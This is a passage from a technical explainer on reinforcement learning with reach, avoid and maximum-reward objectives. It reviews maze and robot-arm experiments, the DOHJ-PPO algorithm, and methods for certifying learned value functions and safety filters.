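One experiment tested this on a row of five states, s0 to s4, where the agent can move left, stay or move right. An action earns 1 if it ends in s4, x (between 0 and 1) if it ends in s2, and 0 otherwise. The best policy under both objectives is to go to s4 and stay there. Each round updated the value of every action, except that updates for actions ending in s4 were skipped with probability 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 to imitate a task where the agent rarely sees the goal. When updates were skipped often, the maximum version found the best policy in far fewer rounds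 than the other version.

A calculation with γ = 0.9, x = 0.8 and initial estimates of 0 shows why. Under the sum, staying in s2 for ever is worth 8 and going on to s4 is worth 9. But the estimate for staying in s4 rises slowly towards 10 (1, 1.9, 2.71, ...), so moving right from s2 looks better than staying only after about 20 updates, or about 200 rounds if the algorithm skips nine in ten of these updates.

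Under the maximum, the first update for moving from s3 to s4 sets that move's value to 1, which is already correct. Moving right from s2 is then worth 0.9, while staying there first is worth at most 0.81. With the same skipping, the first update for moving from s3 to s4 comes after about ten rounds on average.

### Mazes and robot arms

Veviurko and colleagues then adapted two widely used algorithms, PPO and TD3. Both train two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. PPO learns from fresh runs of the current policy, while TD3 also reuses stored experience. In the adapted versions, both networks receive the running maximum as an extra input.

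In the first task, the agent steers a ball through a maze by accelerating it, and succeeds if the ball reaches the goal within 1,000 steps. One maze has a fixed goal, and the other has two possible goal positions. There were six reward functions:

- One gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere.
- One grows as the straight-line distance to the goal shrinks.
- Four depend on the number of cells still to cross, and reward only every k-th cell along the way, for k = 1, 2, 3 or 4.

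The maximum versions learned to reach the goal for all four values of k. The ordinary versions tended to fail when k was large, because the agent settled in a rewarded cell short of the goal. When only the goal was rewarded, results were inconsistent because agents seldom found it by chance. When the reward was based on straight-line distance, success depended heavily on the layout, because the ball can be close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall.

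With k = 3, an agent might settle in a rewarded cell short of the goal. The ordinary algorithms used the same rewards minus 1, which Veviurko and colleagues had found to work better for them. For TD3, staying in the rewarded cell three cells from the goal then gives about −0.34 per step, and crossing the two cells beyond it gives −1 per step. The agent has to learn that reaching the goal makes up for these lower rewards. An agent scored by its maximum keeps credit for the best cell it has visited, so leaving can't lower its score.

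Another test replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. The version of TD3 that receives the running maximum still solved the maze. A version using the update of Gottipati and colleagues, which doesn't track the running maximum, was highly inconsistent. This fits the earlier argument that their recursion can rank policies wrongly when outcomes are random.

The last two tasks use a simulated robot arm with seven joints. In Fetch-Push, the arm pushes a puck to a target, and in Fetch-Slide, it slides the puck to a target beyond its reach. The reward was based on the distance between the puck and the target. The maximum version of TD3 learned both tasks, while ordinary TD3 learned neither. Veviurko and colleagues note that standard methods need special techniques to solve these tasks. They did not compare their agent with those techniques, so the result only shows an improvement over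 ordinary TD3.

The settings also differed between the versions:

| Setting in the maze | PPO, sum | PPO, maximum | TD3, sum | TD3, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| λ | 0.95 | 1 | – | – |
| Steps per stretch of experience | 1,024 | 2,048 | – | – |

At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away is discounted to 13% of its value, compared with 82% at γ = 0.999. The parameter λ controls how much PPO relies on its critic. With λ = 1, PPO uses the observed rewards up to the end of each stretch and the critic's estimate only at that point. Setting λ = 1 reduces bootstrapping under any objective, so we can't tell from the PPO results how much of the gain came from using the maximum.

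The TD3 comparison is cleaner, since γ is the only listed setting that differs. The tuning of the maze reward favoured the ordinary algorithms, because Veviurko and colleagues chose its shape using those algorithms, with ten random seeds for each option, and then used the same shape for the maximum versions.

### Learning two objectives at once

Sharpless and colleagues developed an algorithm called DOHJ-PPO for the reach-always-avoid and reach-reach tasks. It relies on their decomposition, which turns each task into a simpler one with a special reward. For reach-always-avoid, this reward is r_safe = min{r, V_A}, where V_A is the avoid value. The algorithm has to learn V_A, so it trains one actor and critic for the main task and another pair for avoidance. Each round of training works as follows:

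1. The main actor and the avoid actor both collect runs.
2. The avoid critic estimates V_A in every state that the main actor visited, which gives r_safe there.
3. The main critic moves towards the target (1−γ) min{r_safe, q} + γ min{ q, max{r_safe, V′} }, where V′ is its own estimate for the next state.
4. The avoid critic moves towards (1−γ) q + γ min{q, W′}, where W′ is its own estimate for the next state.
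5. Each actor becomes more likely to choose actions that turned out better than its critic had predicted.

Suppose a state has r = 3 and q = 5, and the avoid critic estimates V_A = 1. Then r_safe = 1. If the main critic values the next state at 2 and γ = 0.99, the target is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.99. To judge actions in step 5, the algorithm applies the same formula over stretches of one step, two steps and so on, then averages the results, giving longer stretches less weight.

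For reach-reach, the algorithm trains two extra pairs of networks, one for each goal. Their critics supply the values in the special reward r_both, and all three critics use the discounted reach update.

This design loses some of the advantage that Veviurko and colleagues describe. In their chain, the target at the goal is a reward the agent has observed. Here r_safe and r_both contain estimates from other networks, so the target can change even at the goal. Sharpless and colleagues still train all the networks together, partly for simplicity and partly so the main task can guide the sub-tasks.

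That guidance comes from what they call coupled resets, in which each sub-task run starts from a state the main actor has visited. An avoid actor trained separately might learn to stay safe in a distant corner, and its critic would be unreliable near the goal, where the main task depends on it. Sharpless and colleagues report that without coupled resets, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard baselines such as constrained PPO. They give no numbers for this, but it means that the special rewards alone were not enough and that the gain also depended on where the sub-task runs began.

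PPO's actors choose actions at random during training, and the updates average over those choices. For the reach-avoid update, Sharpless and colleagues prove that the resulting value never exceeds the best discounted value and that some policy attains that best value. Random exploration therefore doesn't change the value the algorithm is designed to find when transitions are deterministic. The proof does not cover random transitions.

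### Eight simulated tasks

They tested DOHJ-PPO on two tasks for each of four simulated bodies, after 50 to 150 million steps of training:

| Body | Reach-always-avoid | Reach-reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | get its head to a point beyond a low ceiling without falling or hitting a wall | get its head to two points, one at each end of its track |
| F16, a fighter jet | fly through a target zone, then turn before the wall behind it | fly through a high and a low target zone |
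| SafetyGym, a point robot | drive to the middle of a box with eight obstacles | visit two opposite corners |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | jump over one obstacle and reach a spot in front of another, touching neither | run to a point ahead and a point behind |

In several of these tasks, the easiest way to reach one objective prevents the agent from reaching the other. Hopper can reach a target by diving at it, but after a dive it can't hop back to the second target. The jet can reach its target zone at full speed and then have no room to turn.

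Sharpless and colleagues compared DOHJ-PPO with ten other methods on 1,000 test runs from new starting positions. Of the ten, four maximise a reward under a constraint, three come from reachability (including RESPO and RC-PPO from the previous section), and three come from temporal logic and from learning with several rewards.

On every task, DOHJ-PPO came first or second in completing both objectives. It was the only method that did well on both kinds of task, and its lead was largest on HalfCheetah, the most complex body. It also tended to finish fastest. Nearly all the methods often achieved one of the two objectives, but few often achieved both.

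In the reach-always-avoid tasks, an agent can achieve one objective by staying safe and never approaching the goal, so the rate of achieving both objectives is the better basis for comparison.

With 1,000 test runs, random variation between runs can shift the measured success rate by only about 3 percentage points either way. Training adds more uncertainty, because the same algorithm can produce a good policy with one random seed and a poor one with another. Running more tests on the same policy doesn't reduce the uncertainty from training.

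The learning settings support the claim that DOHJ-PPO needs little tuning. All four bodies used networks of the same size, and γ always rose from 0.995 to 0.999 or 0.9995 during training. The starting learning rate was the same for three bodies and about three times higher for the jet. However, the researchers chose the goals and hazards themselves to bring out the conflict that DOHJ-PPO is designed to handle.

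### What the other methods were built for

None of the ten methods was designed for exactly these tasks. The reach-avoid method doesn't account for what happens after arrival, so its objective permits the crashes in the reach-always-avoid tasks. DOHJ-PPO's better performance than this method shows that the new objective is needed, but not that DOHJ-PPO is the best way to learn it.

DSTL, the temporal-logic baseline for reach-reach, learns how to reach each goal separately, then starts with the goal that has the lower value without checking whether the other will still be reachable. In the earlier example of a hall with three doors, the reach values were 8 for the first goal and 6 for the second. DSTL would begin with the second goal and enter the right-hand room, from which the robot can't return. It would score 0, although the best possible score for both goals is 5.

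Constrained PPO needed more adaptation, and Sharpless and colleagues tried three versions for reach-reach. The most faithful version rewarded the smaller of the two running maxima and required the agent to reach both goals, but it performed worst by far. The best version used the sum of the two maxima instead, in both the reward and the constraint. Its constraint requires only that the two largest rewards add up to at least 0, so an agent can satisfy it while missing a goal, for example with a largest reward of 10 for one goal and −8 for the other.

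A stronger comparison would give an ordinary algorithm the same memory and reward it for increases in the correct combined score. Nägele and colleagues' method of turning a maximum into a sum could be extended to do this. For reach-reach, the agent would remember both running maxima and receive a reward whenever the smaller one rose. It would pursue the same objective without the decomposition, so the comparison would show what the extra networks contribute.

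### Adding noise

Sharpless and colleagues also added three levels of random noise to HalfCheetah's velocities and compared DOHJ-PPO with the three best baselines for each task. With noise, DOHJ-PPO's updates are only approximate, because they take averages and maxima in the wrong order.

In reach-always-avoid, DOHJ-PPO's best success rate was 8 to 22% above that of the next best method up to moderate noise. At the highest noise level, all the methods did equally badly. In reach-reach, its lead was above 30% in three of the four settings, counting the one without noise, and above 15% at moderate noise. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the paper describes DOHJ-PPO as doing twice as well as DSTL in three of the four settings. DSTL reached its own best performance sooner.

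These figures come from the best of three training runs at each point, measured on 256 test runs. Reporting only the best run can hide unreliable training. Suppose one method is trained three times and succeeds in 90%, 20% and 20% of test runs, while another succeeds in 70% each time. The first has the better best result, 90% against 70%, but its average is only 43%. An engineer who can train several times and test the results might still prefer the first method, but one who trains only once would prefer the second.

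### Other benchmarks and real machines

*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a benchmark for jointed robots with more demanding test conditions. It trains two standard algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic, with five random seeds each, and averages the results over 4,096 test environments. It also includes agents that act at random or stand still, which would expose a task where doing nothing counts as partial success. For reach-avoid, it compares the trained agents with one that learned only to reach. Running DOHJ-PPO and the maximum versions of PPO and TD3 on tasks like these would test them outside the settings their developers chose.

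Tests on real machines mostly concern values learned for avoidance and filtering. Jiang and colleagues tested their collision-avoidance controller in a real vehicle. They fitted its values to recordings of extreme driving, so the car didn't have to practise near-crashes, and used the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues with the sign reversed. Their test is evidence that such a value can help on a real road, but the agent did not learn by maximising its largest reward through trial and error.

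So and colleagues, including Sharpless and Herbert from the DOHJ-PPO team, flew a small Crazyflie drone with a task policy that was unsafe on its own. They then flew it with a safety filter, and with a filter for the whole temporal-logic instruction. The flights apply the theory of combined values to hardware, but they test filters placed over an existing policy, whereas DOHJ-PPO trains the policy itself.

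## What remains of the guarantee when the value function is learned?

The induction on hitting time proves that an optimal policy exists, but not that an agent can learn one. The contraction argument proves that an algorithm can learn one if it stores a separate value for each state in a table and keeps updating every state. Its values then converge to the discounted solution, and the greedy policy is optimal if γ is high enough. Neither proof shows that a particular neural network has learned the right values. A network doesn't store its values separately, so changing its weights to correct the value of one state also changes the values of others.

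El-Hajj and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their method. Each round of training computes updated values for a sample of states and then fits the network to them. The update alone is a contraction, but the update followed by the fit may not be, so they leave open whether training converges. There are bounds on how fitting errors build up for sums of rewards, but El-Hajj and colleagues leave extending them to maxima and minima to future work.

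A standard counterexample for discounted sums also works for the discounted reach update. State A leads to an absorbing state B, and both have a reward of 0, so both true values are 0. Suppose the network has a single weight θ and gives A the value θ and B the value 2θ. It can represent the true values by setting θ = 0. If θ is positive, the update produces a target of 2γθ for both states, and the weight that fits these targets best by least squares is 1.2γθ. At γ = 0.99, θ grows by about 19% per round, without limit. If the values were stored in a table instead, the largest error would shrink by 1% per round. If θ starts below 0, the first round gives the correct answer, because the reward of 0 is larger than the network's estimate.

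### Small errors near a tie

Even a network with very small errors can produce a useless policy. In the four-state chain at γ = 0.999, staying in s0 is worth about 4.988 and moving to s1 about 4.993. If the network's value is 0.003 too high in s0 and 0.003 too low in s1, the agent stays in s0 for ever and scores 0 instead of 5. The agent is guaranteed to choose correctly in s0 only if both errors are below about 0.0025, or one part in 2,000 of the range of rewards.

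The difference is small because V(s0) is itself a weighted average of r(s0) and V(s1). Rearranging the equation gives

V(s1) − V(s0) = (1−γ)(V(s1) − r(s0)).

A lower γ widens this gap but makes the agent less willing to travel for a better reward. The table compares the chain with the earlier choice between a reward of 4 one step away and a reward of 5 three steps away. Each entry is the amount by which the better option's value exceeds the other's:

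| γ | Moving on instead of staying in s0 | Going for 5 instead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

At γ = 0.85, even exact values lead the agent to the wrong reward. At γ = 0.999, the right action has the highest exact value in both cases, but a tiny error in the values can make the agent wait for ever.

An engineer usually can't measure the error in a value, because the true value is unknown. The Bellman residual, the amount by which one more update would change the value, is easier to compute. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) uses it to bound the error. If the residual is at most ς in every state and the largest error is E, then E ≤ ς + γE, so E ≤ ς/(1−γ). The argument works for any update that is a contraction with factor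 γ. To guarantee the right choice in s0, the residual has to be below about 0.0000025 at γ = 0.999, while a residual of 0.011 is small enough at γ = 0.93.

### Checking the policy instead of the values

In a finite deterministic world with a known transition function, an engineer can check a proposed policy without trusting the network's values. With n states, a memoryless policy reaches no new states after n − 1 steps, so simulating it for that long from each state s gives its exact score, u(s). If no action leads from any state to one with a higher score, no single change of action improves the policy. When the objective is the largest reward over time, such a policy is optimal, as an earlier section explained.

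The agent that stays in s0 fails this check, since u(s0) = 0 and u(s1) = 5. The failed comparison also shows which action to change.

This check needs a run from every state, which is impossible for a drone whose positions and speeds form a continuum. A single successful simulated run still proves that the goal is reachable from its starting state, but if the run fails, another policy might have succeeded.

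### Errors near zero

For safety, the sign of the avoid value matters most. If the learned avoid value is within ε of the true one everywhere, its sign can still be wrong at any state whose true value is within ε of zero. With ε = 0.05, a doomed state with a true value of −0.02 can have a learned value of 0.01, and a safety filter would let the agent enter it.

If the engineer knows ε, they can fix this by counting only states with a learned value above ε as safe. All of these states have a positive true value, but the rule may exclude safe states with true values up to 2ε.

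A margin for errors in the learned value does not cover errors in the learned policy. Tabbara and Yang (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, point out that the learned policy may not achieve the safety that the learned value predicts. The system can crash under the learned policy even when it starts from a safe state whose learned value is correct.

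Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, describe a margin δ that accounts for both errors. It is the highest learned value of any state from which the learned policy fails, so the policy succeeds from every state with a learned value above δ.

Subtracting δ makes a filter intervene earlier but doesn't improve the policy it then follows. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) notes that the subtraction leaves the gradients of the value function unchanged. A controller that steers in the direction in which the value rises fastest therefore takes the same actions as before.

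### Guarantees from sampled runs

Finding δ exactly would again require a run from every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate the failure rate from a random sample:

1. Choose a margin δ and draw N random states with a learned value above it.
2. Simulate the learned policy from each state and count the failures, k.
3. Choose a small β, the probability with which the guarantee may be wrong, and find an ε for which

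Σ_(i=0)^k C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N runs. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the policy fails from a fraction ε of these states. With confidence 1 − β, the true fraction is therefore at most ε. Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction, a method for putting error bounds on a model's predictions, gives the same formula.

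If no run fails, the condition is (1−ε)^N ≤ β, so the engineer needs

N ≥ ln(β) / ln(1−ε).

For ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, this gives 688 runs. Lin and Bansal aim for ε = 0.01% and β = 10^(−16), which requires about 368,000 runs without a failure. Halving ε roughly doubles the number of runs, whereas halving β adds few because the number depends only on the logarithm of β.

Tests of the method used three simulated cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. In one test, the learned policy failed in 731 of 3,684,118 runs, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the tested set is safe. Compared with a method that requires a sample without failures, allowing some failures lowered the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% but increased the certified volume by about 45%.

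A reach-avoid task, in which a simulated rocket with six state variables had to reach a landing zone without entering no-go zones, was harder. At first, no part of the learned set met the 99.99% standard. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network to predict the score that its own policy achieved in simulation, weighting overestimates 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. After that, they could certify a sizeable set.

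These percentages apply to a state drawn at random from the certified set, not to each state in it. If the unsafe states are clustered and a robot keeps starting among them, it can fail every time. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a set with a conformal guarantee need not be close to the full reachable set.

Testing many margins and keeping the best can also undermine the guarantee, because each test is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample. For 100 margins, the simplest correction divides β by 100, which raises the number of runs needed for each margin from 688 to 1,146. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) uses multiple hypothesis testing to get one guarantee that holds for all candidate margins at once. In simulation, the method updated and certified a robot's reach-avoid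 set in real time as the robot's surroundings changed.

### Proofs about the network

Formal verification can rule out errors at every point of a region, including points that were never sampled. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) express the network as a formula and use a solver to search for a state and time where the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation by more than a chosen bound. If the solver proves that no such point exists, a theorem turns the bound on the violation into a bound on the value's error. If the solver finds such a point, they retrain the network with extra samples nearby.

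They demonstrated this on a point moving along a line, with two state variables and a network of 16 neurons:

| Error bound | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 s | violation found |
| 0.27, after retraining | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 s | violation found |

Further training could not achieve the last bound. With the reported constants, the function that defines the set of starting states never falls below −0.5, so an error of 0.243 is large by comparison. The solver also limits the network's size, because each extra neuron complicates the formula.

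In their 2026 work on residuals, Solanki and colleagues certified a larger network, with two layers of 40 neurons, for a similar two-variable system. The value is a discounted sum of costs that are negative in the target and zero elsewhere, so it is negative exactly where the point can reach the target. The solver certified an error of at most 0.1, which guarantees that the point can reach the target from every state with a learned value below −0.1.

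The guarantee covers only states near the target because, as before, discounting shrinks the values of distant states. Here a state t seconds away has a value no lower than −0.5e^(−t). The network's actual errors were about 0.01, so its value can fall below −0.1 only within about 1.7 seconds of the target, even though the point can reach the target from every state. Solanki and colleagues also note that retraining on the solver's counterexamples may never produce a network that passes.

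Faster methods are appearing. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports verified networks for all nine control tasks in its benchmark.

### Bounding nearby runs

Another approach uses one simulated run to certify all the starting states near its own. If the run succeeds with a margin, and no run from a nearby start can drift far enough to use up that margin, runs from all the nearby starts succeed too. *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) obtains guarantees without any failure probability, and describes tests on a 12-variable drone race with real drones and a 10-variable highway simulation. But worst-case drift can grow quickly. If the distance between two runs can increase by 10% per step, it can be 17 times as large after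 30 steps.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, replace the worst case with the largest drift seen in a sample of paired runs. They use the formula

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of quantities to estimate. For ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, it gives 158.2, and they use 158 pairs in a simulated drone race with 12 state variables. Computing the certificate takes less than a second.

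The calculation has a gap. It bounds the drift at each time step separately, each bound having a 10% chance of being wrong, but the proof uses the bounds for many steps together. With 30 steps and one bound per step, d is 30 and the formula requires 739 pairs. Computing 158 pairs takes less than a second, so at that rate 739 would take less than five seconds.

During the race, their system follows the learned policy inside a certified region and otherwise switches to a model-based controller that tries to return the drone to such a region. No safety guarantee applies while the drone is outside. A control step took 125.6 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds available, so the software would have to run faster on a real drone. Smith and colleagues stress that their error rates apply to the states they sampled, not to the states the drone encounters in flight.

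### What accuracy cannot fix

All these checks compare the network or its policy with a model, so even an exact value function can lead to a crash if the model is wrong. In the earlier example, a car at a speed of 4 needed more than 6 metres to stop. If ice lets the brakes lower its speed only on every other step, starting with the first, it needs more than 12 metres. The filter would still count the car as safe at 10 metres, though it could not stop in time.

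Adding an opponent to the model, as in the earlier games, protects against any disturbance within a stated range. Simulation is then a weaker test, because random gusts seldom form the worst possible sequence. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

The existence theorem itself can fail when the policy can't observe the full state. Suppose a robot must turn left at one junction and right at the next to reach its goal, but the two junctions look identical in its camera images. A memoryless policy that uses the true state can make both turns, but one that uses only the image must turn the same way each time. Memory solves this problem, because the robot can count junctions. Memory doesn't help a car whose brakes have failed since it last used them, because the failure becomes apparent only when the car needs to stop.

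Measurement errors are a particular problem for a maximum because they don't cancel out, as most of them would in an average. Suppose the robot whose reward is 1 minus its distance from the charger in metres parks 2 metres away, so its true reward is −1. If each distance reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a metre, the largest of 1,000 measured rewards will be about 0.6 on average, and the robot will appear to have reached its charger although it hasn't moved.

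Finally, a reward function can fail to capture what the designer wanted, just as a safety filter's hazard function can. In Lin and Bansal's rocket experiments, the state includes the rocket's speed and tilt, but the landing target depends only on its position. So a rocket that hits the landing zone upside down at full speed counts as a success, and the 99.99% guarantee doesn't exclude it.
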